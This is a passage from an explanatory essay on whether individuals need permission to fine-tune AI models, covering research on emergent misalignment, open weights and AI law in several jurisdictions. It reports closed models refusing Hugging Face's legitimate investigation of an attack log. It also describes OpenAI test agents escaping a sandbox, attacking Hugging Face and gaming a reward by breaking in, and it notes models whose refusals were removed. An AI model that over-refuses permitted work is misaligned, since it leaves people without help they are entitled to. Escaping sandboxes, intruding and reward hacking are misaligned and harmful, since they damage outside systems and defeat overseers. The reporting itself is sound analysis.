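The 20% rate came from eight questions that the researchers had picked because they drew out interesting answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Another AI model scored the answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, gave hostile answers only about 5% of the time. Training on 500 examples had much less effect than training on 6,000. However, when the work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported rates as high as 50%.

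Other groups have reproduced the effect with cheaper methods. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on examples of bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous sports tips. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and a rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it, whereas Ruth's had rank 16. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that such training strengthened patterns inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the damage.

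Ruth's 600 letters are honest, so she has little reason to fear this problem. If her charity routinely threatened landlords with lawsuits it did not intend to bring, the letters would contain roughly the kind of deception the experiments used, though nobody has tested such a set. Comparing the model's drafts with the 60 letters she kept back would not reveal the problem, because it shows only whether the model writes like her.

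She is more likely to weaken the model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), trained Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in their test before the training and about 16% afterwards. This matters very little for someone who drafts housing letters on her own laptop, but it matters more if she uploads the retrained model for strangers to use.

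Some people deliberately remove models' safeguards, a practice the Financial Times tested in May 2026. CBS News searched Hugging Face for a term used for models whose makers had removed the models' refusals, and found more than 8,000 models.

### What independent training has made possible

GPT-J was useful for much more than GPT-4chan. When EleutherAI released it in 2021, OpenAI offered its larger model, GPT-3, only as a paid service, so customers could read what GPT-3 wrote but could not examine its internal calculations. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that OpenAI had once withheld, using a method that requires access to a model's weights. They scrambled the model's input so that it could no longer complete a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, then restored its internal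 calculations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer.

Open models also helped research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which gave them no access to the model's internals. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then reproduced the effect in small open models, so anyone with a single graphics card could study its causes.

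Independent training has also served languages that large companies neglect. Masakhane, a volunteer network, brought together people across Africa, many with no formal training in the field, to build translation systems for their own languages. They began with a shared program that beginners could run online for free, and native speakers helped judge the results. By 2020 the network had published benchmarks for more than 30 languages. Few companies would have been willing to pay for most of that work.

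Masakhane trained many of its early models on JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish in hundreds of languages. The organisation's terms did not allow this kind of copying, and it refused when Masakhane asked for permission. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had instead started by asking speakers to record their language. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to train a speech recogniser and has kept control of the recordings since.

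Te Hiku asked permission first and still built something useful, but it was collecting new recordings from a community it already served. The Masakhane volunteers needed large amounts of existing text, and for some African languages religious translations were almost the only text available.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious intrusion of 2026 came from a laboratory. OpenAI later explained that in May and June it began training several research models by reinforcement learning that it did not intend to release. It tested models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from the outside world. One test, ExploitGym, measured whether a model could find and exploit security flaws on its own.

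The agents turned Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software, into a message board, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, an AI research institute, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days in July. They were looking for a way to pass the test.

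Hugging Face processes datasets that users upload, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attackers submitted a malicious dataset that ran their code on one of its machines. They used that access to collect passwords and other credentials, and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

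The agents could have done more damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that they sent every destructive command to its cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. Most of their 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models on its site.

Hugging Face's staff needed an AI model to read a log of more than 17,000 events so they could reconstruct what had happened. They first tried leading closed models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and they did not send any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

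This is a strong example of what open weights are good for, although Hugging Face's business depends on them. The company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Anthropic or OpenAI could let verified investigators bypass those safeguards, which would have removed the immediate obstacle but still sent the credentials to an outside company. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies signed a letter that July urging governments not to ban open weights, partly because defenders need capable models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. One investigation can't settle that dispute, because attackers could use the same model.

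### Does institutional permission predict safety?

OpenAI had authorised the tests, and it had a security team and software to watch for suspicious activity. According to Axios, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet about a month before 27 June. On that date, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff with the authority to stop the test traced the activity to agents moving through the network and decided to let the test continue.

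OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the system, copied the original and received a reward for the correct answer. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models broke into real systems during pre-release testing, so an employer's approval does not guarantee safety.

This doesn't show that approval is useless. These laboratories were testing models more capable than almost anything an individual could run, on tasks that rewarded breaking into computers. A hobbyist running the same test on the same model would probably have had no alarm at all. Nobody has a fair comparison, which would hold the model and the task constant.

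News reports can't supply the missing comparison. If one in 10,000 of the 61,408 people whom Lee and colleagues counted on r/LocalLLaMA had caused serious harm, there would be about six cases. At one in 1,000, there would be about 61, and many could have gone unreported. Shambaugh had a blog and an audience, and his attacker identified itself. A tenant harmed by an agent like Ruth's might have nothing to report. Harm caused by laboratories is easier to count because there are few laboratories and journalists watch them closely.

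It also matters who gives permission and what it covers. OpenAI could authorise a test on its own machines but would need Hugging Face's permission for one on Hugging Face's. Microsoft could approve Tay without consulting the people Tay would insult. An ethics board would at least have had to consider the 4chan users whom Kilcher's bots deceived. It might have let him train the model but forbidden him to release the bots. Whether people affected by a system should have a say, and how, is a separate problem.

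Institutions do make it easier to find out afterwards what happened. OpenAI published a 37-page report, and Alabama's attorney general's office subpoenaed the company. The independent groups METR and Redwood Research produced 91 pages of their own, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May and June. There is no comparable record for MJ Rathbun. Its operator remains anonymous and, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, deleted the machine it ran on.

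## Does any law now require an individual to ask permission?

The operator of MJ Rathbun almost certainly needed no licence to run the agent, wherever they live. As of December 2026, no general AI law in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom or China requires an individual to get approval before fine-tuning a downloaded model at home. Legal duties mostly begin when the person releases the model, uses it at work or offers it to the public. The main exceptions are laws against making a model for certain purposes.

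A licence requirement makes an activity illegal until an authority approves it. Other rules can look similar but don't involve asking permission. Registration requires a person to give an authority some details before going ahead, and a reporting duty requires information, often after something has gone wrong. A ban prohibits an activity without offering a way to get permission. Most of the duties that AI developers now face involve publishing or reporting information, and the most demanding apply to companies far larger than Ruth's charity.

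### What the EU's AI Act leaves alone

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It puts most duties on "providers", who develop a system or model and supply it or put it to use under their own name. Other duties fall on "deployers", who use a system under their own authority. An individual can be either, so a person working alone avoids these duties only by fitting an exemption or falling outside the definitions.

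The exemption that matters most for Ruth's weekend is Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before anyone places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The developer doesn't need to belong to a university or publish results. If Ruth lived in Dublin, she could train adapters every weekend, and the Act would not apply until she put one to use.

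That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Ruth's agent will be operating in those conditions from Monday, when it starts answering landlords, as Kilcher's bots were once they began posting on 4chan.

The Act does require approval for one narrow class of experiments. Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems on real people, when the tests take place before release and outside an official testing scheme. High-risk systems include some that rank job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Whoever runs the test must submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The people in the test must usually give informed consent. The rule might cover a program that decided which tenants should receive housing benefit, but it wouldn't normally cover one that drafts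 letters.

A separate exemption in the EU AI Act covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work. The word "solely" is one difficulty, because researchers often publish their models and a company may start using one soon afterwards. A recital to the Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles, adds that all research should follow recognised ethical standards, but this does not require a hobbyist to go through an ethics board.

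Article 2(10) exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The exemption covers someone whose agent argues with their own landlord, but not Ruth, who uses hers for work. She still doesn't need a licence. Her main duty under the Act is likely to come from Article 50, which requires providers to make sure that people dealing directly with an AI system know they are doing so, unless that is already obvious. Ruth assembled the agent herself, so she or the charity may count as its provider.

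Privacy law is a bigger problem for Ruth. The General Data Protection Regulation also exempts purely personal activity, but a charity's case files do not qualify, so the charity would need a lawful basis for using the tenants' personal data. If the project was likely to put tenants at high risk, the charity would have to assess that risk first, and consult the data protection regulator if it couldn't reduce it enough. Of these laws, this comes closest to making someone ask before starting a project like Ruth's, and the duty falls on the organisation responsible for the data.

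Paragraph 12 excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, including OpenClaw, from the Act. The exclusion does not apply if someone supplies the system as a high-risk one, or if the system falls under the Act's banned practices or transparency rules. Open-source models have a separate, narrower exemption.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

If Ruth uploads her adapter to Hugging Face, she can no longer rely on the exemption for development before release. But the Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply an answer. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act and has said it will follow its interpretation.

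The rules cover "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks particular to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of a significant change is the use of more than one third of the original training compute.

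Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train Ruth's eight-billion-parameter Llama on 15 trillion tokens. The threshold for that model is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a hobbyist would have to repeat that job 500,000 times to reach the threshold, or train once on five trillion tokens. Ruth would have to train on her 900,000 tokens more than five million times.

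The line can fall much lower if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. The Commission then uses a third of a fixed threshold. For most models that means a third of 10²³ FLOP. For a model with systemic risk it means a third of 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced. At October's H100 price and the same assumed speed as before, the three cases compare as follows:

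| Original model | Line for the modifier | Time on one H100 | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, compute known | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 19 years | $457,000 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.6 years | $63,000 |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 264 years | $6.3 million |

The middle figure is not much more than the $50,000 that Gokaslan and Cohen estimated for their copy of GPT-2, so a determined individual with a sponsor could reach it, though few would have a reason to. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet its criterion and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

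The guidelines don't make clear whether one developer's successive modifications are counted together, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick. Orrick advises developers to keep a running total. It is similarly unclear whether modifications are counted together when a chain of strangers build on one another's models, and in that case nobody is in a position to keep the total.

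Orrick also concludes that the duty to document a modification below the threshold implicitly remains with the original provider, even though the Act doesn't require modifiers to give that provider any information. Meta can't describe the effects of Ruth's letters if she never tells Meta about them. Orrick sees a possible exception when people release a modified model under their own name or trademark, as hobbyists on Hugging Face often do. If a court took that view, many more hobbyists would count as providers. The Commission is unlikely to enforce the rule that way because of its emphasis on compute.

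Hobbyists may have a simpler defence. Under the Act, a model reaches the market only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. The Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as an example of reaching the market, but the upload must still meet that definition. Someone who gives away an adapter for fun has a good argument that no commercial activity is involved, though the argument is weaker for a consultant who does it to attract clients.

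Even a fine-tuner who crossed the threshold and became a provider would not need a licence. They would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data used for it. If the original model carried systemic risk, they would also have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission does not approve models before training or release, but it can demand changes, have a model withdrawn and, since August 2026, impose fines.

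Providers of open-source models can skip the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary of training data. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and charge nothing for the model, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta, and the Commission lists that kind of restriction as disqualifying. Ruth's adapter would carry Llama's terms, so she probably couldn't use the exemption. She is unlikely to need it, because her training falls so far below the one-third line.

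### Whom the American state laws cover

The United States has no federal law that requires a licence to train or release an AI model. Three states have passed laws aimed at the most advanced developers. Montana, by contrast, has passed a "right to compute" law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish information about each new frontier model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. None of these developers needs California's approval to train or release a model.

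Ruth would not become a frontier developer under California's definition by fine-tuning a model on 10 million tokens, even if someone else had used 10²⁶ FLOP to train it. A frontier developer must personally have used, or intend to use, that much compute. People who modify very large open-weight models might worry because California counts the compute from later fine-tuning as well as from the original run, so a small adapter could appear to have a total above 10²⁶ FLOP.

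New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble the Californian law, and it now covers developers above the same levels of compute and revenue. These developers must publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and file details about themselves with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The filing is a form of registration, and the office does not decide whether a company may train a model.

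Illinois's SB 315 also selects developers by their compute and revenue. A hobbyist falls far outside such laws. To meet the Californian and New York thresholds, a person would have to spend $190 million renting chips for 10²⁶ FLOP and run a business with half a billion dollars in annual revenue. A 10-million-token fine-tune of Ruth's model uses about one 208-millionth of that compute.

These laws can still affect individuals indirectly. If a company decides that publishing a model's weights creates too much risk or paperwork, hobbyists cannot train that model. But the company makes that decision, and no state official has to review what hobbyists do with the models it does publish.

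### China regulates services to the public

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023 and cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The exclusion doesn't list individuals, but someone who trains a model at home and offers no public service is still outside the scope of the Measures.

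An individual who opens a chatbot to the public, however, counts as a service provider, because the definition includes individuals. Providers have duties concerning training data, personal information, labelling and the content their systems generate. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. The Measures call this a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence, because regulators examine services before accepting them and companies generally wait for acceptance before launching.

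If Ruth lived in Shanghai, she could train the adapter in private without making that filing. Her agent's emails to landlords might not count as a public service either, though the Measures don't define "the public" precisely. It would be much harder to argue that the Measures don't cover an advice service open to every tenant in the city. Chinese laws on personal data, copyright and illegal content apply to private work too.

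### Laws against a purpose

Some laws apply however little compute a person uses. The clearest example is an offence the British government announced in February 2025 as part of its crime and policing legislation. It covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Making such images was already illegal, including with AI, but the new offence would let prosecutors act before anyone has used the tool to produce one.

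The wording covers things "made or adapted" for this use. A general image model that someone could misuse is not automatically illegal, but a small adapter trained for this use would be. Training one might take less than an hour on a gaming graphics card and would never reach a compute threshold.

Such an offence hinders safety testing, because a tester may have to try to produce abuse images to find out whether a model can, and trying is itself a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests under set conditions. The same test would then be legal for an authorised organisation but illegal for an independent researcher at home, however good the researcher's motives.

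The AI Act also bans AI systems for certain purposes, including some forms of social scoring and exploiting people's age or disability to cause them significant harm. The bans cover supplying, putting into service and using such systems. Unlike the British offence, they do not make private possession a crime.

A Tennessee bill for the 2026 legislative session, SB 1493, shows how broad a law of this kind could become. As introduced, it would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide, to give emotional support through open-ended conversation, or to simulate a human being. Second-degree murder is in the same class in Tennessee. Because the introduced text had no compute threshold, it could have applied to an individual who trained a companion chatbot for a lonely relative. It might also have applied to Ruth, who trained a model to write like her.

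The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal from Senator Mark Warner, would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Depending on its definitions, the ban could cover some of the thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers have removed their refusals. It could also cover tools that researchers use to find weaknesses, unless the law exempts them.

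Laws based on a tool's purpose don't restrict ordinary experiments, but they require prosecutors to prove that purpose. This is easy when someone openly states the purpose or trains the tool only on illegal material, but much harder when a model can write both fraud warnings and fraudulent emails. Police also may not learn of a private model until its owner shares it or uses it to hurt someone.

### Proposals for prior approval

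Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed something much closer to a general licence in her National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, while smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release.

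The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether it would cover a freelancer who sells fine-tuned models or a charity that builds one agent. Jayapal modelled the charters on the supervision of national banks, and many of the conditions assume a large organisation. Each company would have an independent chief safety officer and board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Applying these conditions to a one-person business would amount to a ban, so any workable bill would need to exempt companies below a certain size. As of late November, Jayapal had not introduced a bill.

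Her supporters consider the principle ordinary. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they do business. The comparison suits a company that releases a frontier model to millions of people, but it suits private fine-tuning less well, because someone training an adapter on a laptop isn't serving customers or patients.

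Senate negotiators have discussed a narrower power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a draft that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would apply only to the most capable models and would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

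Under a power to block, unlike a licence, a developer can release a model unless the government stops it. The risk of being blocked could still lead companies to seek informal approval first, especially if they share their test results with the same officials. The draft was unpublished when Stan described it in September, so its exact reach remained uncertain. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with such models, and a home fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model falls far short of those models.

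The talks stalled later that month. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the elections, he said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

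Other proposals also focus on large developers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would cover only the biggest companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and the expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

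A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers to take part in federal tests before deployment. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it applies only to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text on congress.wiki would forbid any "person" to deploy such a system without complying, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. Whether the bill would apply to someone who modifies an open-weight model above that threshold depends on what counts as developing and deploying.

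The proposal most likely to reach individuals is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Under the bill, no "person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligent AI, which it defines to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that developing or distributing certain advanced models short of superintelligence would require government authorisation. Individuals outside any company who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

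That definition is unlikely to cover a hobbyist fine-tuning today's Llama 3.1 8B. The phrase about easy modification matters more for the largest open-weight models, since a regulator might decide that modest fine-tuning or a better agent program would bring one within the ban. The bill also covers acquiring superintelligent systems, so someone could break the law just by downloading a model. The risk of that would depend on how the new federal department tested models and how clearly it warned people. The bill was still in committee in November.

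The elections made some form of regulation more likely, but they did not settle which form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. In early December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final law or whether federal rules should replace state ones.

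Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. In the next Congress, most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats will have. President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. A federal licensing law would therefore need considerable Republican support.

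## Is there a right to train an AI system, and what could override it?

If Congress passed a licensing law, someone would probably challenge it in court, claiming a right to train models without permission. The US Constitution doesn't mention such a right. Defenders of the right derive it from the rights to property and free speech, and they persuaded Montana's legislature to enact a version of it.

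### Montana's test

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits how the state, its agencies and its cities can restrict the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Any such restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so if Ruth lived in Montana, the Act would cover both her laptop and the program that trained her adapter. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

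American courts apply a very similar test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. They judge most economic laws far more leniently. The essay *The Right to Compute*, which supports Montana's approach, explains that a judge will uphold an economic law if there is any conceivable reason for it, even one that legislators never considered. Under Montana's test, the state must give the reason and show that the restriction is necessary.

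If Montana required a licence for all fine-tuning, the rule would probably fail because it would not be narrowly tailored. The state could point to a compelling interest in preventing fraud, but the rule would cover thousands of harmless adapters to reach a few dangerous ones. A rule that an AI agent must identify itself as a machine when it emails strangers would have a better chance, because the Act lists preventing deception of the public as a compelling interest. It also lists preventing harmful deepfakes, preventing nuisances from data centres, and risk planning for infrastructure that AI controls. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could add preventing a catastrophe.

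The words "lawful purposes" could make the right circular. If they mean any use the law currently allows, the legislature could ban unlicensed training and so remove it from the Act's protection. It is more sensible to read "purposes" as what the person is trying to achieve. Writing to landlords would remain lawful even if the state banned fine-tuning, so the state would still have to justify the ban. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make a law pointless, which favours this reading. Under it, Montana could still punish people who train models for fraud.

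The phrase "fundamental rights to property and free expression" may also narrow the right. The main clause covers restrictions that infringe those rights, so the state could argue that a challenger must first prove such an infringement. The findings in Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) support a broader reading, because they apply the test to "any restrictions" on private ownership or lawful use.

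A more serious weakness is that the Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or pass a conflicting law unless the state constitution prevents that. The Act's findings connect the right to the constitution's clauses on property and expression, but judges decide what those clauses mean. Supporters therefore overstate the Act's effect when they say it will force Montana's legislature to justify new AI laws. The Act is more useful against a city council or a state agency.

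It does not limit Congress, because the Act expressly leaves federal law unchanged. It also does not bind the other parties whose permission Ruth might need, so Meta can still enforce its licence and her charity can still forbid the project.

### The same bill in other states

Much of Montana's wording also appears in the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts legislation for states to copy. Testifying for the group in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Morabito (2026) argued that such a law moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government but is not a "blank check" for people who break other laws.

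New Hampshire first considered a constitutional right to compute, which would have been stronger than an ordinary law because it would also have bound later legislatures. A House committee opposed the amendment by 17 votes to 0, and the House killed it on 7 January 2026, according to New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025). The House passed an ordinary bill by voice vote in March, in a week when members also rejected safeguards for AI and data centres, as Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* reports. In May the Senate sent the bill for further study, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. Of the 108 people and groups who submitted testimony, 96 opposed the bill, according to Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), though people who write to a committee are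 rarely a fair sample of the public.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would explicitly protect "development" and "deployment", so its wording suits people who train models better than Montana's does. But it restricts only local governments and state agencies, and it defines "agency" to exclude the General Assembly, so Ohio's legislators would explicitly keep the power to restrict computing that Montana's legislators keep in practice. The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) supports the idea but argues that the bill's list of compelling interests gives regulators too much latitude. For example, the list could let them punish an AI company for a deepfake that a user made.

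A House committee approved an amended version of the Ohio bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by mid-August. Any Ohio bill not enacted by 31 December will expire, as the National Law Review's *Ohio Lame Duck Legislative Update* (2026) explains. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) repeats most of Montana's text. The bill went to a committee in January 2026 and had made no further progress by June, according to LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026).

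### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment could protect Ruth in every state, and against Congress as well. The argument that it covers software comes from a fight over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish it anywhere foreigners could read it, including on the internet. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas to one another. They found that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, and that it gave officials almost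 unlimited discretion. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place, so the ruling has no binding force.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, won a more lasting but narrower victory. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that the government may have good reason to regulate what code does. Courts review such regulations under intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a rule serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and not restrict much more speech than necessary. In 2001 a court in New York used this reasoning to uphold an order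 against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs.

Weights are harder to classify than source code. An expert who opened Ruth's adapter would see about 42 million numbers but couldn't find in them any idea she was trying to express. She didn't choose any of those numbers, and their only practical use is to make a model produce text. The Bernstein panel did not decide whether its reasoning applied even to object code, the machine-readable form of an ordinary program.

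But people can't read the contents of a music file either, and it can still carry speech. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) bases the case for protection on the choices people make in building a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a website's selection of what to show its users as editorial judgement. Barthold argues that AI companies exercise the same judgement when they choose training data and decide how a model should behave, and that the public has a right to receive the results. This argument fits Ruth's adapter quite well, because she chose 600 letters to make a model write like her. The comparison with a music file is weaker, because a recording plays back what somebody performed, while her adapter leads a model to write new sentences.

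The blog post *LLMs and SCOTUS* goes much further, claiming that almost all regulation of AI is unconstitutional because the output of a language model is speech. A reader replied that only the output is speech, and that rules on training data, safety testing or discrimination regulate conduct. The reader has the better argument, since newspapers have strong protection for what they print but still have to follow fire codes and employment law.

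A recent case also suggests that courts will allow some regulation of training. California requires developers of generative AI publicly available in the state to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge found that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that he treated the summary as commercial information that helps people choose between products. The decision is only weak evidence that courts would uphold a licence requirement, because having to disclose training data is a much smaller burden than having to wait for permission to train.

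Requiring a licence to publish weights is therefore more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than requiring one to train in private, because private training is closer to conduct. Both requirements are more vulnerable than a rule about what an agent does to other people. The text file that gave MJ Rathbun its character is ordinary English, so a rule about which opinions such a file may contain would restrict speech even if weights are not speech.

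Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, justify any refusal and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Courts also require clear criteria, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. A licensing law for weights that met these conditions would have a better chance of surviving if courts later ruled that weights are speech.

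In 2026, the White House intervened without such conditions over Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model. It had no specific power to block a release and no published threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". After another intervention against Anthropic, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. A small developer would have been even less able to resist such pressure.

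### What liberty protects

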